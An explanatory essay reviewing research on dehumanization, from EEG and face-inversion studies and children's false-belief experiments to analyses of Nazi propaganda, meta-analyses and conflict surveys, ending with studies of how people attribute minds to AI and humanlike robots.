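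In an invented example, a participant's P300 is 8 microvolts higher for dolls than for Italian faces, but only 5 microvolts higher for dolls than for Romanian faces. The participant has distinguished dolls less sharply from Romanians than from Italians. Vaes and colleagues interpret this as dehumanization, because the difference between a person and an object is smaller when the person is Romanian.

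They first used the method in 2019 with pictures of scantily dressed men and women. Doll-like figures stood out less among the women than among the men. When the people in the pictures were not sexualized, the figures stood out equally among women and men.

Four later studies used faces. *The timeline of mentalization* (2021) reports experiments by Ruzzante and Vaes with Black and White faces, and with Italian and Romanian ones. The N170 already differed between humans and dolls, by the same amount for the ingroup and the outgroup. The P300 difference was smaller for outgroup faces. This difference also correlated with the results of a timed sorting task that measured how readily participants associated each group with having a mind. This suggests that the P300 is related to attributing minds, but the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

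Group membership made no difference to the P300 in one of the four studies. Ruzzante and Vaes (2024), in *Configural face processing and its influence on the timeline of mentalization*, showed 28 Italians upright and upside-down faces of white men, labelled "Italians" or "Romanians". Dolls stood out less among upside-down faces than among upright ones, whatever the label. Vaes and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the orientation of each face more than the label, which appeared only at the start of each block.

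That may be right, but this study also compared the groups in a particularly well-controlled way. Each face was presented as Italian to some participants and Romanian to others, so the faces themselves couldn't explain a difference. With Black and White faces, familiarity could explain a difference, because people find it harder to tell apart faces from other ethnic groups and may also find it harder to spot a doll among them.

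The two papers also describe the early phase differently. Ruzzante and Vaes write that turning faces upside down affected mind detection, but according to the 2026 review, the N170 distinguished humans from dolls regardless of how the researchers changed the faces. Both can be true if turning the faces changed the N170 by the same amount for humans and dolls, a possibility Ruzzante and Vaes had considered in advance.

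More broadly, the P300 measures how much a doll stands out. Calling this "mind attribution" assumes that participants tell dolls from people by whether they have minds, but they could instead look for smooth skin or glassy eyes. The sorting task partly supports the researchers' interpretation, but a participant who rarely looks closely at Romanian faces might also be slower to associate Romanians with minds.

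### Upside-down faces

Ruzzante and Vaes turned faces upside down because of earlier research on how people recognize faces. We usually see an upright face as a whole, using the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth. Psychologists call this configural processing. Turning a face upside down disrupts this processing and makes the face harder to recognize, but we recognize most objects just as well upside down.

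Turning pictures upside down gives researchers a way to test whether people look at someone as they would at an object. In 2016, Katrina Fincher and Philip Tetlock reported that participants recognized the faces of alleged criminals about as well upside down as upright. Bernard and others had found the same for pictures of sexualized women. In these studies, what participants knew or assumed about a person seems to have changed how they looked at that person.

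Hugenberg and others tested the reverse in the same year by changing how participants could look at a face and measuring what they thought of the person. Participants attributed fewer human traits to people whose faces were upside down. Because the researchers chose each face's orientation, it must have caused the difference, but it's less clear how it affected participants' thinking. Ruzzante and Vaes mention that people are also worse at reading emotions from the eyes in an upside-down face. A participant who can't tell what someone is feeling may give cautious ratings without thinking that the person feels less.

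In another method, participants view a series of faces that gradually change from a doll into a human, and indicate when the face starts to look human or alive. Making the eyes more prominent changes that point. The results for groups are harder to interpret. *The Emergence of Belief Attribution and Dehumanization Are Associated* (Zhou and Hare, 2026) describes a study in which adults saw minds more readily in ingroup faces than in outgroup faces. Vaes and colleagues cite other studies in which an ingroup face had to look more human than an outgroup face before participants accepted it as human. The first result could mean that people are generous towards their own group, and the second that they are strict about who belongs to it. If researchers can explain either result as dehumanization, the measure is not a strong test.

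### Children who understand false beliefs

Children's descriptions of other people may be the most direct evidence of omission. The Association for Psychological Science's *Like Adults, Children Show Bias in Attributing Mental States to Others* describes research by Niamh McLoughlin and Harriet Over with five- and six-year-olds. Without being asked whether the characters had thoughts, the children were more likely to describe what characters were thinking and feeling when the characters belonged to their own group. But the children also said they preferred their own group, and people may have more to say about those they like.

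Zhou and Hare asked whether children need to understand minds before they can rate others as less human. They tested 117 children aged three to six in Kunshan, China, and then another 130 aged three and four. Each child chose green or yellow, put on a wristband of that colour and joined a team supposedly competing against the other colour.

The children also heard stories that tested whether they understood false beliefs. In one, Fangfang puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Lili secretly moves the ball to a box. Children who understand that someone can believe something untrue expect Fangfang to look in the basket. Those who don't will often point to the box, because that is where the ball is.

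The children then used a row of increasingly human pictures to rate how well each team "fit the definition of being human". They also rated how much they liked each team. The table separates children who correctly answered at least one question about beliefs from those who correctly answered none.

| Average rating from 0 to 3 | Own team, human | Other team, human | Own team, liked | Other team, liked |
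|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: 94 who understood | 2.54 | 1.29 | 2.64 | 1.35 |
| First experiment: 23 who did not | 2.35 | 2.17 | 2.70 | 1.96 |
| Second experiment: 89 who understood | 2.54 | 1.73 | 2.80 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment: 41 who did not | 2.05 | 2.46 | 2.68 | 2.32 |

All four groups liked the other team less than their own, but only children who understood false beliefs rated the other team as significantly less human. The difference remained after Zhou and Hare controlled for age and gender and, in the first experiment, verbal ability.

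The children who were worst at thinking about minds dehumanized the least. If dehumanization were only a failure to think about minds, we might expect them to do it the most. Children seem to need some ability to think about minds before they can rate a team as less human, which fits the idea that people have to detect a mind before they can deny it. The result is therefore more about denying minds than failing to notice them.

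The study is also weaker evidence that dehumanization and dislike are separate than it first appears. In the second experiment, children who understood beliefs also liked the other team less than those who didn't, so both attitudes varied with this ability. And Zhou and Hare tested each child only once, so they can't show that learning about beliefs leads to dehumanization. Another ability that develops at the same age, such as planning and controlling one's responses, might explain both. Zhou and Hare reply that the children who failed the belief questions could evidently use a scale, since they still favoured their own team on the liking scale. The belief stories may also have influenced the ratings, because all the children heard them before rating the teams.

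### Inattention and moral concern

In the same experiments, the experimenter told children that spicy hamburgers would hurt the other team's tummies and make them cry, then had the children decide how spicy that team's burgers should be. In the first experiment, 51 children could also follow what one person believes about another person's beliefs. Among them, those who rated the other team as less human chose spicier burgers, but this link was only marginally significant after Zhou and Hare controlled for how much the children liked each team. The researchers found no link among the other children. In the second experiment, only 15 children had the more advanced ability, too few for a proper test.

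Studies that measure children's mind denial more directly have found inconsistent effects on behaviour, although children's blatant dehumanization of others predicts bullying and a wish to punish, according to *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children’s Evaluation of Gender*.

Some experimental evidence comes from seven studies of adults by Fincher and Tetlock. Ruzzante and Vaes report that these studies link the change in how people look at wrongdoers' faces with a greater readiness to punish them. A person who sees a face as a collection of parts may find it easier to be harsh. But knowing about a crime already gives people a reason to punish it, so to test this, researchers need to change how people look at the face without changing what they know about the person. The EEG studies can't settle this because they compared brain responses with a sorting task,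 not with how participants treated anyone.

Harris applies the idea to the 2008 financial crisis. He suggests that lenders could approve subprime mortgages only by ignoring the distress buyers would feel when they lost their homes, and thinking instead about their commission. This is a plausible example of omission that does harm without hostility, but it isn't evidence. A lender might equally have imagined the distress and wanted the money anyway, or expected house prices to keep rising.

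Medicine is a harder case, because paying less attention to a patient's mind may sometimes help the patient. In *Dehumanization in Medicine*, Haque and Waytz (2012) want hospitals to reduce harmful dehumanization, but argue that doctors may benefit from attending less to what patients feel. A surgeon who vividly imagined the pain of every cut would find it hard to concentrate, and a doctor who shared every patient's distress would soon be exhausted.

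This argument separates attention from moral concern. The surgeon may be operating because she cares greatly about her patient's interests, and may serve them best by not thinking about his feelings for an hour. The argument doesn't justify ignoring his feelings on the ward round. His dread doesn't affect where she should cut, but it may stop him from mentioning a symptom or make him agree to an operation he doesn't want, and she can find that out only by asking him.

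## Whether dehumanization leads to harm or only expresses dislike

Dehumanization seems to explain atrocities only if perpetrators see their victims as less than human and this makes the victims easier to harm. *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2019) calls these two premises together the dehumanization hypothesis and disputes both.

Either premise could be false while the other is true. A prison guard may call the prisoners rats but know that they are people. Or he may really think of them as less than human, but beat them because he believes they deserve it. We would observe the same insult and beating in both cases, so historical records of the two together can't establish the hypothesis. Hatred could also produce both, and then "dehumanization" would be another name for intense dislike.

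### Rats that commit treason

Over begins with Nazi propaganda. In *The Jewish World Plague* (1939), Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and deceivers. Other propagandists accused them of murder, treason and plotting to dominate the world. Only a person can be a swindler or a traitor. Over takes this argument partly from the philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Paul Bloom, who think propagandists implicitly recognize their victims as human when they make such accusations. Manne adds that nobody would bother to keep reminding a rat that it is a rat.

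People also compare themselves and those they love to animals. American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on a flag to represent their own side, while Rwandan propagandists called Tutsis snakes. Parents call toddlers little monkeys. Anyone who treats the Rwandan comparison as dehumanization and the American one as pride needs to identify a difference between them other than hostility.

Over is equally sceptical of laboratory evidence. In a 2008 study by Goff and others, White participants implicitly associated African Americans with apes. Participants who had first seen ape-related words were also more likely to condone police violence against a suspect, but only if the suspect was African American. Over finds these associations deeply problematic, but argues that associating two things doesn't mean thinking they are alike. A laboratory rat can learn to associate a grey square with food,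 but it doesn't try to eat the square. This answers the first result well, but the second is harder to dismiss because the words affected participants' judgments of violence, though perhaps by making the suspect seem dangerous rather than less human.

Over also doubts that people deny minds to the groups they despise. Critics of drug addicts often call them greedy and weak-willed, which are claims about their minds. And as we saw in the experiments on emotions and traits, people readily attribute human vices to groups they dislike.

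If propagandists know that their victims are human, we need another explanation for why they keep calling those victims animals. Over's explanation is that animal insults are efficient. Calling a group "the enemy" presents it as a threat, but calling its members lice also implies that they are dirty, low in status and all alike. The comparison can also suggest what to do with them, since people exterminate lice and put oxen to work. Calling a group dolphins would be odd but not very offensive, even though dolphins aren't human either.

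Florence Enock and Over later found, in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (2023), that participants attributed undesirable but human traits, such as corruption and arrogance, to groups that others had described with animal slurs. Enock and Over conclude that the slurs increase harm by changing how socially desirable a group seems.

This account explains the mixture of insults in Esser's text well. But propagandists choose words for their effect on an audience, so Esser's accusations of treason are no better evidence of his private beliefs than his comparisons with worms. Over also warns that scholars have searched the historical record mainly for examples that support the hypothesis. Her own examples are open to the same objection, which is one reason she calls for systematic analyses of propaganda.

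### Human and subhuman at once

In 2021, Vaes, Paladino and Haslam defended the hypothesis by arguing that dehumanization comes in degrees. On this view, Esser's accusations are compatible with the hypothesis, because a swindler has human intelligence but lacks the moral sensibility that people also consider human.

This reply makes the hypothesis more plausible but also harder to test. Over points out that people usually consider their own group less sneaky and ruthless than other groups, and that nobody calls this self-dehumanization, although sneakiness is a human quality too. Defenders of the hypothesis therefore have to say which human qualities matter.

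One answer is that people use "human" as a standard as well as a description. Researchers sometimes ask participants whether a group is human in one sense but not truly human, considering "what it really means to be human". Participants who agree still classify its members as biologically human but think the group fails to meet a moral standard, much as we might say that a corrupt judge is no judge at all. This answer makes sense of the Nazis' beliefs, but it brings dehumanization very close to moral condemnation.

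David Livingstone Smith, the philosopher who treats dehumanization as absolute, gives a different answer. In his view, dehumanizers believe that their victims look and sound human but have a subhuman essence. Similarly, we think a counterfeit banknote lacks what makes a banknote real, even if it looks exactly like money and a shopkeeper accepts it.

Smith thinks dehumanizers paradoxically see the victim as human and as an animal at the same time. The victim looks human, but they believe the victim is an animal in essence. They can't settle on either view, so they find the victim uncanny in a way that an ordinary rat is not. Smith's theory therefore explains why a propagandist might describe the same people as vermin and as masterminds, and why people might fear them more than they would fear real vermin or ordinary criminals.

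However, Smith's theory fits almost any text. Accusations that only make sense against humans support one half of it and animal insults support the other, so propaganda that mixes the two can't disprove it. His claim that dehumanized people seem uncanny is easier to test, because people who merely hate a group have no particular reason to find its members creepy.

The camp commandant whom Primo Levi described also casts doubt on the first premise, that perpetrators start out seeing their victims as less than human. He said that degrading the prisoners made it easier for the guards to kill them. If he was right, the guards can't have fully seen the prisoners as vermin beforehand, or the degradation would have been unnecessary. His answer does support the second premise, that dehumanization makes killing easier.

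### Cruelty that needs a human victim

Manne uses cruelty as evidence against the second premise, arguing that being recognized as human can put a victim in more danger. People poison rats, but they don't force them to watch other rats die or kill one in public as a warning to the rest. Humiliation and terror only work on a victim who can understand what is happening. Lynch mobs in the United States often claimed to be bringing guilty people to justice, which would have made no sense if they had thought their victims incapable of guilt.

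In 2017, Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham tested whether the role of dehumanization depends on the motive for violence. Instrumental violence is a means to something else, such as money, while moral violence is meant to give victims what the perpetrator thinks they deserve. For example, a factory owner who wants cheap shirts gains nothing from his workers' exhaustion and would rather not think about it, whereas a mob that believes it is punishing a murderer wants him to suffer and to know why.

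Over describes two results from Rai, Valdesolo and Graham. Participants who thought sweatshop workers were less able to make plans or feel love and pain were more willing to endorse sweatshop labour. But thinking about a potential target's mental states increased morally motivated violence. Rai and colleagues conclude in *Reply to Fincher et al* (2018) that people who see less thought and feeling in victims become apathetic, which makes it easier to harm them for gain. People who want to harm someone for moral reasons may instead need to recognize that person's thoughts and feelings.

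Katrina Fincher and others objected that Rai and his co-authors had defined dehumanization too narrowly, as a failure to think about other people's minds. That definition covers mind denial but leaves out other ways of seeing people as less than human. For example, someone may believe that a group's members can plan and suffer but are depraved by nature and incapable of change. Seeing the group as less than human in this way gives that person a moral reason for violence. Rai and his colleagues replied that Fincher's group hadn't disputed their findings and that the broader definition was vague. They considered their own precise definition "a feature of our research, not a bug".

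The experiments are good evidence that mind denial doesn't explain all violence, but they can't rule out a role for other forms of dehumanization in moral violence. Fincher and colleagues, however, need to show that believing a group is depraved involves more than strongly disapproving of it.

Studies of criminal punishment, which is usually a form of moral harm, conflict. In *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, the more participants dehumanized offenders, the harsher and longer the sentences they wanted, and the less suitable they thought the offenders were for rehabilitation. Neither moral outrage nor how much participants liked the offender explained these results. But according to *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024), punishment decisions depend on whether people attribute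 bad traits to someone, not on whether they deny that person human traits.

Over's last objection is that we often take good care of beings we consider less than human. Parents devote themselves to their babies, even though people think babies lack refinement and complex beliefs. Hitler adored his dogs, and Britain's best-known animal charity receives substantially more in donations than its best-known charity for homeless people.

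The hypothesis requires only that dehumanization makes it easier for people to act on a motive for harm they already have. These examples don't refute that, though they do show that not everything we consider less than human is in danger. Nobody has a motive to exterminate babies, and we believe that babies and dogs can feel pain. A man who kicks his own dog might still find it harder to kick a person.

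### Words about Jews in Nazi propaganda

Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, carried out the kind of systematic analysis Over had called for. They collected passages about Jews from 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda published between November 1927 and April 1945, and counted how often the passages used words for agency, such as "plan" and "think", and words for experience, such as "hurt" and "enjoy". They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces moved from more limited shootings to the indiscriminate murder of Jewish civilians.

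If denying people's minds makes mass murder easier, the propagandists should have used fewer and fewer of these words about Jews before July 1941. If it is largely irrelevant, there should be no consistent trend. The researchers also analysed other passages from the same propaganda to check whether the propagandists had simply changed their style.

| | Passages about Jews | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
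| Experience words before July 1941 | Became rarer | Became more common |
| Agency words before July 1941 | No clear trend | Became more common |
| Experience words at July 1941 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Agency words at July 1941 | Sudden increase | Sudden increase |
| Change in the trend for agency words afterwards | Upward, not quite significant | Downward |

The decline in experience words supports the hypothesis. Negative emotion words showed no trend in the same period, so growing hostility doesn't seem to explain the decline. But agency words didn't decline, and they became more common after the mass murder began. The propagandists then used words like "plans", "evil" and "sadistic" more often, and words like "honor" and "benevolent" less often.

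Landry, Orr and Mere suggest that the propagandists first encouraged indifference to Jews and later portrayed them as demons, intelligent but morally subhuman. Many of the men who shot Jewish civilians were traumatized by it, and this portrayal might have helped them believe that their victims deserved to die. The propagandists may also have come to see the Jews as a greater threat once the war against the Soviet Union went badly. Portraying victims as scheming but unfeeling attributes to them the agency that went with blame in the mind survey, while denying them the experience that went with protection.

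The evidence for this sequence is thin. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and more than four-fifths of the months before July 1941 were missing. The decline in experience words was barely significant (p = 0.03). The sudden increase in agency words was about as large in the other passages, so it may not have been specific to Jews. Word counts also can't show whose feelings a sentence describes. For example, "The Jews hurt us" contains an experience word, but it attributes the pain to Germans.

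Dehumanization may also follow violence, as some researchers have proposed for infrahumanization. According to Brennan and colleagues, the sociologist Aliza Luft, who studied the Rwandan genocide and the Holocaust, suggests that perpetrators sometimes begin to use dehumanizing language after the killing has started, to justify what they have done. If so, killers who say in interviews that they didn't see their victims as human may be describing a view they formed after they began killing.

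### Separating dehumanization from dislike

Rai studied mind denial, while most research that links dehumanization to support for violence concerns blatant dehumanization. Landry and colleagues think much of the dispute arises because scholars call both "dehumanization". This may explain why Rai and Fincher disagree, but it doesn't address Over's view that even people who openly call a group less than human may just be expressing hatred.

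To test this, Landry and colleagues combined 120 studies, which had 128,022 participants in total. Every study measured support for violence and either blatant dehumanization, dislike or both. Dislike included cold feelings, intense emotions such as hatred, and prejudiced attitudes such as sexism. On average, support for violence correlated at 0.35 with dehumanization and at 0.16 with dislike. Dehumanization and dislike correlated with each other at 0.40.

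Because people who dehumanize a group also tend to dislike it, part of the 0.35 might really be due to dislike. A regression with both predictors separates the two. For each one, we subtract the part of its correlation that the other can account for, then divide by the share of variation that the two predictors don't have in common:

Dehumanization: (0.35 − 0.16 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) = 0.286 / 0.84 ≈ 0.34

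Dislike: (0.16 − 0.35 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) = 0.020 / 0.84 ≈ 0.02

If two people dislike a group equally, but one dehumanizes it by one standard deviation more, we would expect that person's support for violence to be about a third of a standard deviation higher. Among people who dehumanize a group equally, how much they dislike it makes almost no difference to their support for violence.

The published figures are 0.30 for dehumanization and 0.04 for dislike, and the second is not significantly different from zero. They differ slightly from ours because we used the three correlations above, which the researchers had estimated separately. For the regression, they estimated all three together to account for the fact that many of the underlying results came from the same studies. *Supplemental Material for The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* gives these joint estimates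 as 0.32, 0.15 and 0.38. With these, our formula gives 0.31 and 0.03, and rounding can explain the remaining difference.

Over's supporters could reply that the studies measured dislike badly. In 63% of cases, they measured only general negative feeling, such as how cold participants felt towards a group. Someone who feels cold towards a political party may have no wish to hurt anyone. Measures of stronger dislike did much better.

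| How researchers measured dislike | Correlation with support for violence |
|---|---|
| General negative feeling | 0.09 |
| Intense emotions, such as hatred | 0.25 |
| Prejudiced attitudes, such as sexism | 0.33 |

We can estimate how much this matters by replacing 0.16 in the formula with 0.33. The effect of dehumanization is then 0.26 and that of dislike is 0.23. Prejudice may also be more closely related to dehumanization than cold feelings are. If we assume that prejudice and dehumanization correlate at 0.60 instead of 0.40, the effects are 0.24 for dehumanization and 0.19 for dislike. This rough calculation suggests that dehumanization would still matter with better measures of dislike, and that dislike would matter too.

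The results also varied with the group participants judged. For wartime and national enemies, the correlation with support for violence was 0.43 for dehumanization and 0.25 for dislike. For disadvantaged groups, such as ethnic minorities, the two correlations were almost the same, at 0.27 and 0.24. For political opponents, dehumanization was still correlated with support for violence (0.26), but dislike had no detectable correlation with it (0.01).

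The sources were not very diverse. Of the 88, 41 were datasets from the researchers' own team, most of them unpublished, and 97% of the results came from the United States, Britain or Germany. Without the team's unpublished data, the correlation for dehumanization hardly changed, but the one for dislike rose from 0.16 to 0.22.

Only a few studies measured aggressive behaviour or asked about past violence, instead of measuring support for violence. In these studies, the correlation was weaker for dehumanization (0.13) than for dislike (0.32), the reverse of the overall pattern. But the confidence interval for dehumanization ran from −0.49 to 0.67, so we can learn almost nothing from these studies about whether people who dehumanize others are more likely to attack them.

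### Samples from four conflicts

Landry and colleagues then ran their own survey of 3,773 people, most of them in countries with recent or ongoing violence. They measured dislike much more thoroughly this time, asking about contempt, anger, disgust and hatred as well as coldness, and about how immoral and unintelligent participants considered the group. In some samples they also asked how many bad traits the group had and how distant and incomprehensible it seemed.

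They also changed the Ascent scale to ask how human a group was, from "not at all human" to "fully human", instead of how "evolved" it was. They added statements about the group's members, such as that they "don't seem truly human". This removes the confusion about evolution, though participants still saw the same picture.

The questions about violence were extreme. Russians and Ukrainians answered questions about war crimes, such as executing prisoners and bombing cities. Israelis and Palestinians answered questions about killing everyone on the other side, and Hindus and Muslims in India about killing the other religion's extremists.

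| Who rated whom | Correlation of dehumanization with support for violence | Effect after controls |
|---|---|---|
| 396 Americans: Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists and paedophiles | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 548 Russians: Ukrainians | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 534 Ukrainians: Russians | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 900 Israelis: Palestinians | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 426 Palestinians: Israelis | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 484 Indian Hindus: Muslims | 0.46 | 0.14 |
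| 485 Indian Muslims: Hindus | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Dehumanization predicted support for violence in every sample, even after the researchers controlled for all their measures of dislike and, in most samples, for traits such as aggressiveness. This finding is much harder to attribute to dislike than the earlier results were. The effect was weakest among Hindus, and the researchers speculate that this may be related to the caste system.

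Landry and colleagues also found that dehumanization was often a stronger predictor than any measure of dislike, and never a significantly weaker one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in most samples they combined their questions about dehumanization into one score but entered several overlapping measures of dislike separately. If hatred, disgust and a belief that the enemy is immoral all reflect the same hostility, the regression divides the effect of that hostility among them, so each looks weak.

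The Palestinian results need particular caution. Of the people who began the survey, 83% dropped out or were excluded. Most of those who remained lived in Jordan, and only seven lived in the Palestinian territories. The researchers suspect that distress about the bombing of Gaza and distrust of American universities led many people to drop out.

### Meaning it literally

In every sample except the Palestinian one, Landry and colleagues asked people who had rated a group at 70 or lower what they had meant, after reminding them of their rating. Participants could say that they considered the group fully human and had been expressing some other attitude towards it, or that they believed "in some sense" that the group was "truly less than human".

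| | Rated the group 70 or lower | Of these, meant it literally |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 55% | 58% |
| Russians | 15% | 42% |
| Ukrainians | 71% | 67% |
| Israelis | 38% | 54% |
| Hindus | 20% | 56% |
| Muslims | 13% | 56% |

Across the six samples, 59% of the 1,180 people who had given these low ratings said they meant them literally. Those who said so made up about a fifth of all participants. So Over is right that many people who call a group less than human are speaking metaphorically, but most of those asked said they were not.

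Ukrainians were far more likely than Russians to give low ratings, although Russia had invaded Ukraine. This fits the idea that people dehumanize those who have harmed them, and it shows that we can't tell from the ratings which side started the violence. Russians may also have been more careful about what they told a survey company in wartime.

After controlling for dislike and for the ratings themselves, people who meant their ratings literally supported violence more than those who didn't, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale. People can give the same rating as a metaphor or as a literal claim, so this difference suggests that the belief matters and not just the insult.

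But "in some sense" doesn't specify which sense people meant. When the researchers asked for reasons, literal dehumanizers described the group as evil, lacking in self-restraint and reason, or lacking in emotion. They were also more likely than the others to call it depraved by nature and to use words related to impurity. Many of them seem to have meant that the group falls short of a moral standard, which is what Fincher's group had described. Some may also have insisted that they meant it so as not to seem careless or insincere.

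Markowitz and Slovic asked people who had given illegal immigrants low ratings for humanness to explain why. According to *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants*, those who didn't take their ratings back considered immigrants less than human, simply disliked them, or thought they deserved to suffer. Those who thought immigrants deserved to suffer rated them as more human than the other two groups did. This fits Rai's argument that people who want to punish someone need to see that person as human. But the ratings from those who thought immigrants deserved to suffer were no different from the ratings of people who took their answers back.

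### Russian soldiers who felt remorse

Surveys can't show that dehumanization causes support for violence. Making people dehumanize a real group would be unethical, so Landry and colleagues tried to reduce dehumanization instead. They randomly assigned 753 Americans to two groups. The first group read a news article about Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders to advance into Ukraine and regretted the invasion. This group also watched videos in which soldiers expressed guilt and disgust at their orders. The second group saw nothing. Everyone then answered questions about Russian soldiers and about whether Ukrainians should commit war crimes against them, such as executing prisoners.

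People who had seen the article and videos dehumanized the soldiers less, by about half a standard deviation, and their support for war crimes was 0.59 points lower on a seven-point scale. But they also disliked the soldiers less on every measure. The researchers therefore used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each attitude. The total effect on support for war crimes was −0.33, of which −0.24 passed through dehumanization, more than through any measure of dislike.

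They also checked which questions participants tended to answer in similar ways. The dehumanization questions formed one group, and those about coldness, hatred and immorality formed another. When the researchers repeated the analysis with these groups, dehumanization still accounted for part of the effect, but the combined measure of hostility did not. This partly answers the concern that dislike seemed to explain little only because they had split it into several measures.

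Mediation analysis still can't establish what caused what. The researchers randomly assigned the videos but only measured the attitudes, and participants answered all the questions in one sitting. Someone who had already decided that the soldiers didn't deserve execution might have rated them as more human for that reason.

The videos also changed more than how human the soldiers seemed, so participants may have wanted to spare them because they seemed more human or because they seemed like better men. A soldier who refuses to attack civilians has done less to deserve punishment, however human he seems. Remorse is especially hard to interpret because, as we saw in the research on emotions, people consider it uniquely human but also much kinder than contempt or arrogance.

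A different film could help separate these explanations by showing soldiers who are unmistakably human but unpleasant, such as men who envy their comrades, hold grudges and scheme for promotion. If seeing people as human protects them, support for executing these soldiers should fall as well. Over predicts that it might rise, because viewers would be thinking about minds they have reason to fear or resent.

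## How people grant and deny minds to machines

A low rating of a machine's mind is not in itself evidence of bias, because a chatbot, unlike a foreign soldier, may well feel nothing. People can also err by attributing more of a mind to a machine than it has. Psychologists call attributing human mental qualities to something that is not human anthropomorphism.

We can still learn from people's judgments of machines by looking at what changes them. Whether a robot can feel doesn't depend on which group people put it in, whether it threatens their sense of being special, or whether someone wants it to work in a mine. If these things affect how much mind people see in the robot, people are not judging it on the evidence alone. Group membership, threat and convenience are also thought to lead people to dehumanize each other.

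Vaes and colleagues think that anthropomorphism, like mind denial, begins when people detect a possible mind. In one study they describe, babies aged six to eight months followed the gaze of people and humanoid robots, but not that of an object without a human form. Adults tend to copy the expressions of people they see, and in another study, the more mindless they thought an android was, the less they copied its expressions.

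### Agency and experience in AI

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) measured the two dimensions of mind separately. They had 651 people each read about one of three fictional AI services. EmpathicMind was a therapy program that responded to subtle emotions, InsightMind diagnosed illnesses from scans and other medical data, and Mind Pre-check summarized survey answers before a therapy session. Participants then rated the service on abilities such as doing things on purpose (agency) and having complex feelings (experience).

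| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| EmpathicMind (emotional) | 4.05 | 2.13 |
| InsightMind (cognitive) | 3.81 | 1.55 |
| Mind Pre-check (plain) | 3.36 | 1.44 |

Participants rated the agency of all three services near the middle of the scale and their experience near the bottom. This fits the earlier finding that people in Australia, China and Italy thought robots mainly lacked emotions and desires. Emotional skills made participants see more experience in a service, but also more agency. Ratings of EmpathicMind's experience varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.47. The average probably combines many people who saw no feeling with a minority who saw quite a lot.

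Kim and McGill had collected these ratings by August 2024, when AI systems were much less capable, from people who had only read a short description. People who talk to a chatbot every day may see more mind in it, but they may also resist doing so. In *Dimensions of AI de-anthropomorphization based on impression integration theory*, Li, Huang and Ni argue that users often deny humanlike qualities to AI that companies have designed to seem human. They distinguish cognitive, emotional and relational forms of this denial.

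It can also be unclear what people mean when they say a machine feels. *What ethical AI and robots could mean* points out that words like "understanding" and "caring", when people apply them to AI, often describe how a system converses rather than what it experiences. A participant who gives EmpathicMind a 4 for feelings may think the system has feelings, or may only think it handles other people's feelings well.

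### Unease at humanlike machines

Robots that look almost human often unsettle people more than less humanlike robots do, an effect known as the uncanny valley. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) describes an explanation that Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, two of the psychologists behind the mind survey, helped to develop in 2012. In their account, a humanlike robot disturbs us because it reminds us of the human ability to feel, but we don't believe it has that ability.

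Another explanation is that such robots blur the line between humans and machines. In studies that De Freitas and colleagues review, humanlike robots made people worry about human distinctiveness, and this worry was associated with resistance to service robots and less support for robotics research. These reactions were stronger in people who believed more strongly that human nature is unique. They resemble reactions to an outgroup that threatens an ingroup, with all humans as the ingroup. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception of AI Threat*, published in 2025, fits this idea, since people who say "we" may be thinking of themselves as part of a group.

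The two explanations predict different reactions from people who come to believe that robots really can have minds. These people should feel more comfortable if the mismatch causes the unease, but less comfortable if the blurred boundary causes it.

De Freitas and colleagues showed each participant one of two videos. One made participants more inclined to believe that robots could have conscious minds, and the other made them less inclined. Participants then answered questions about humanlike robots on scales from 0 to 10.

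| | "No mind" video | "Mind" video |
|---|---|---|
| Robots could have a conscious mind | 3.02 | 6.36 |
| Comfortable in a shop staffed by robots | 3.88 | 5.11 |
| Interested in a robot companion | 1.87 | 3.50 |
| Robots blur the line between humans and machines | 4.08 | 5.06 |
| Robots threaten human jobs | 6.35 | 6.09 |

People who had seen the "mind" video felt more comfortable, as the mismatch explanation predicts. They also thought that robots blurred the boundary more, but this worry evidently didn't make them less comfortable overall. A better speaker can't explain the difference, because participants had found the speaker in the "no mind" video more convincing and knowledgeable. However, participants only imagined the robots, and few wanted one as a companion after either video.

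The same experiment provides weaker evidence on whether people care more about a machine they think has a mind. Participants chose which of two real organizations would receive a dollar from the researchers. After the "mind" video, 50% chose the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, compared with 40% after the other video, but the difference was not significant. The researchers had also described the society as working to advance humanlike robots, so people may have chosen it because they wanted such robots to exist, rather than because they cared how people would treat them.

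### One face with two labels

Studies of existing robots can't easily separate bias from good judgment, because these robots do lack many human abilities. De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked people to imagine a robot identical to a human in appearance and mind.

In their first experiment, 204 people saw either one of today's humanlike robots or a photograph of a person. The researchers told some of those who saw a photograph that it showed a human, and others that it showed an advanced robot. Participants expected to feel less comfortable with the person in the photograph when they believed it was a robot, though more comfortable than with the real robots. The faces were the same under both labels, so they can't have caused the difference, as in the brain study that labelled the same faces "Italian" or "Romanian".

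Further experiments linked this discomfort to participants' belief that the robots lacked qualities such as consciousness and a soul, and that belief to the robots' lack of biological origins. In interviews, many people preferred humans to robots even after the researchers assured them there would be no difference, and many eventually gave biology as the reason. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to people's feeling that a perfect copy of a painting lacks something essential.

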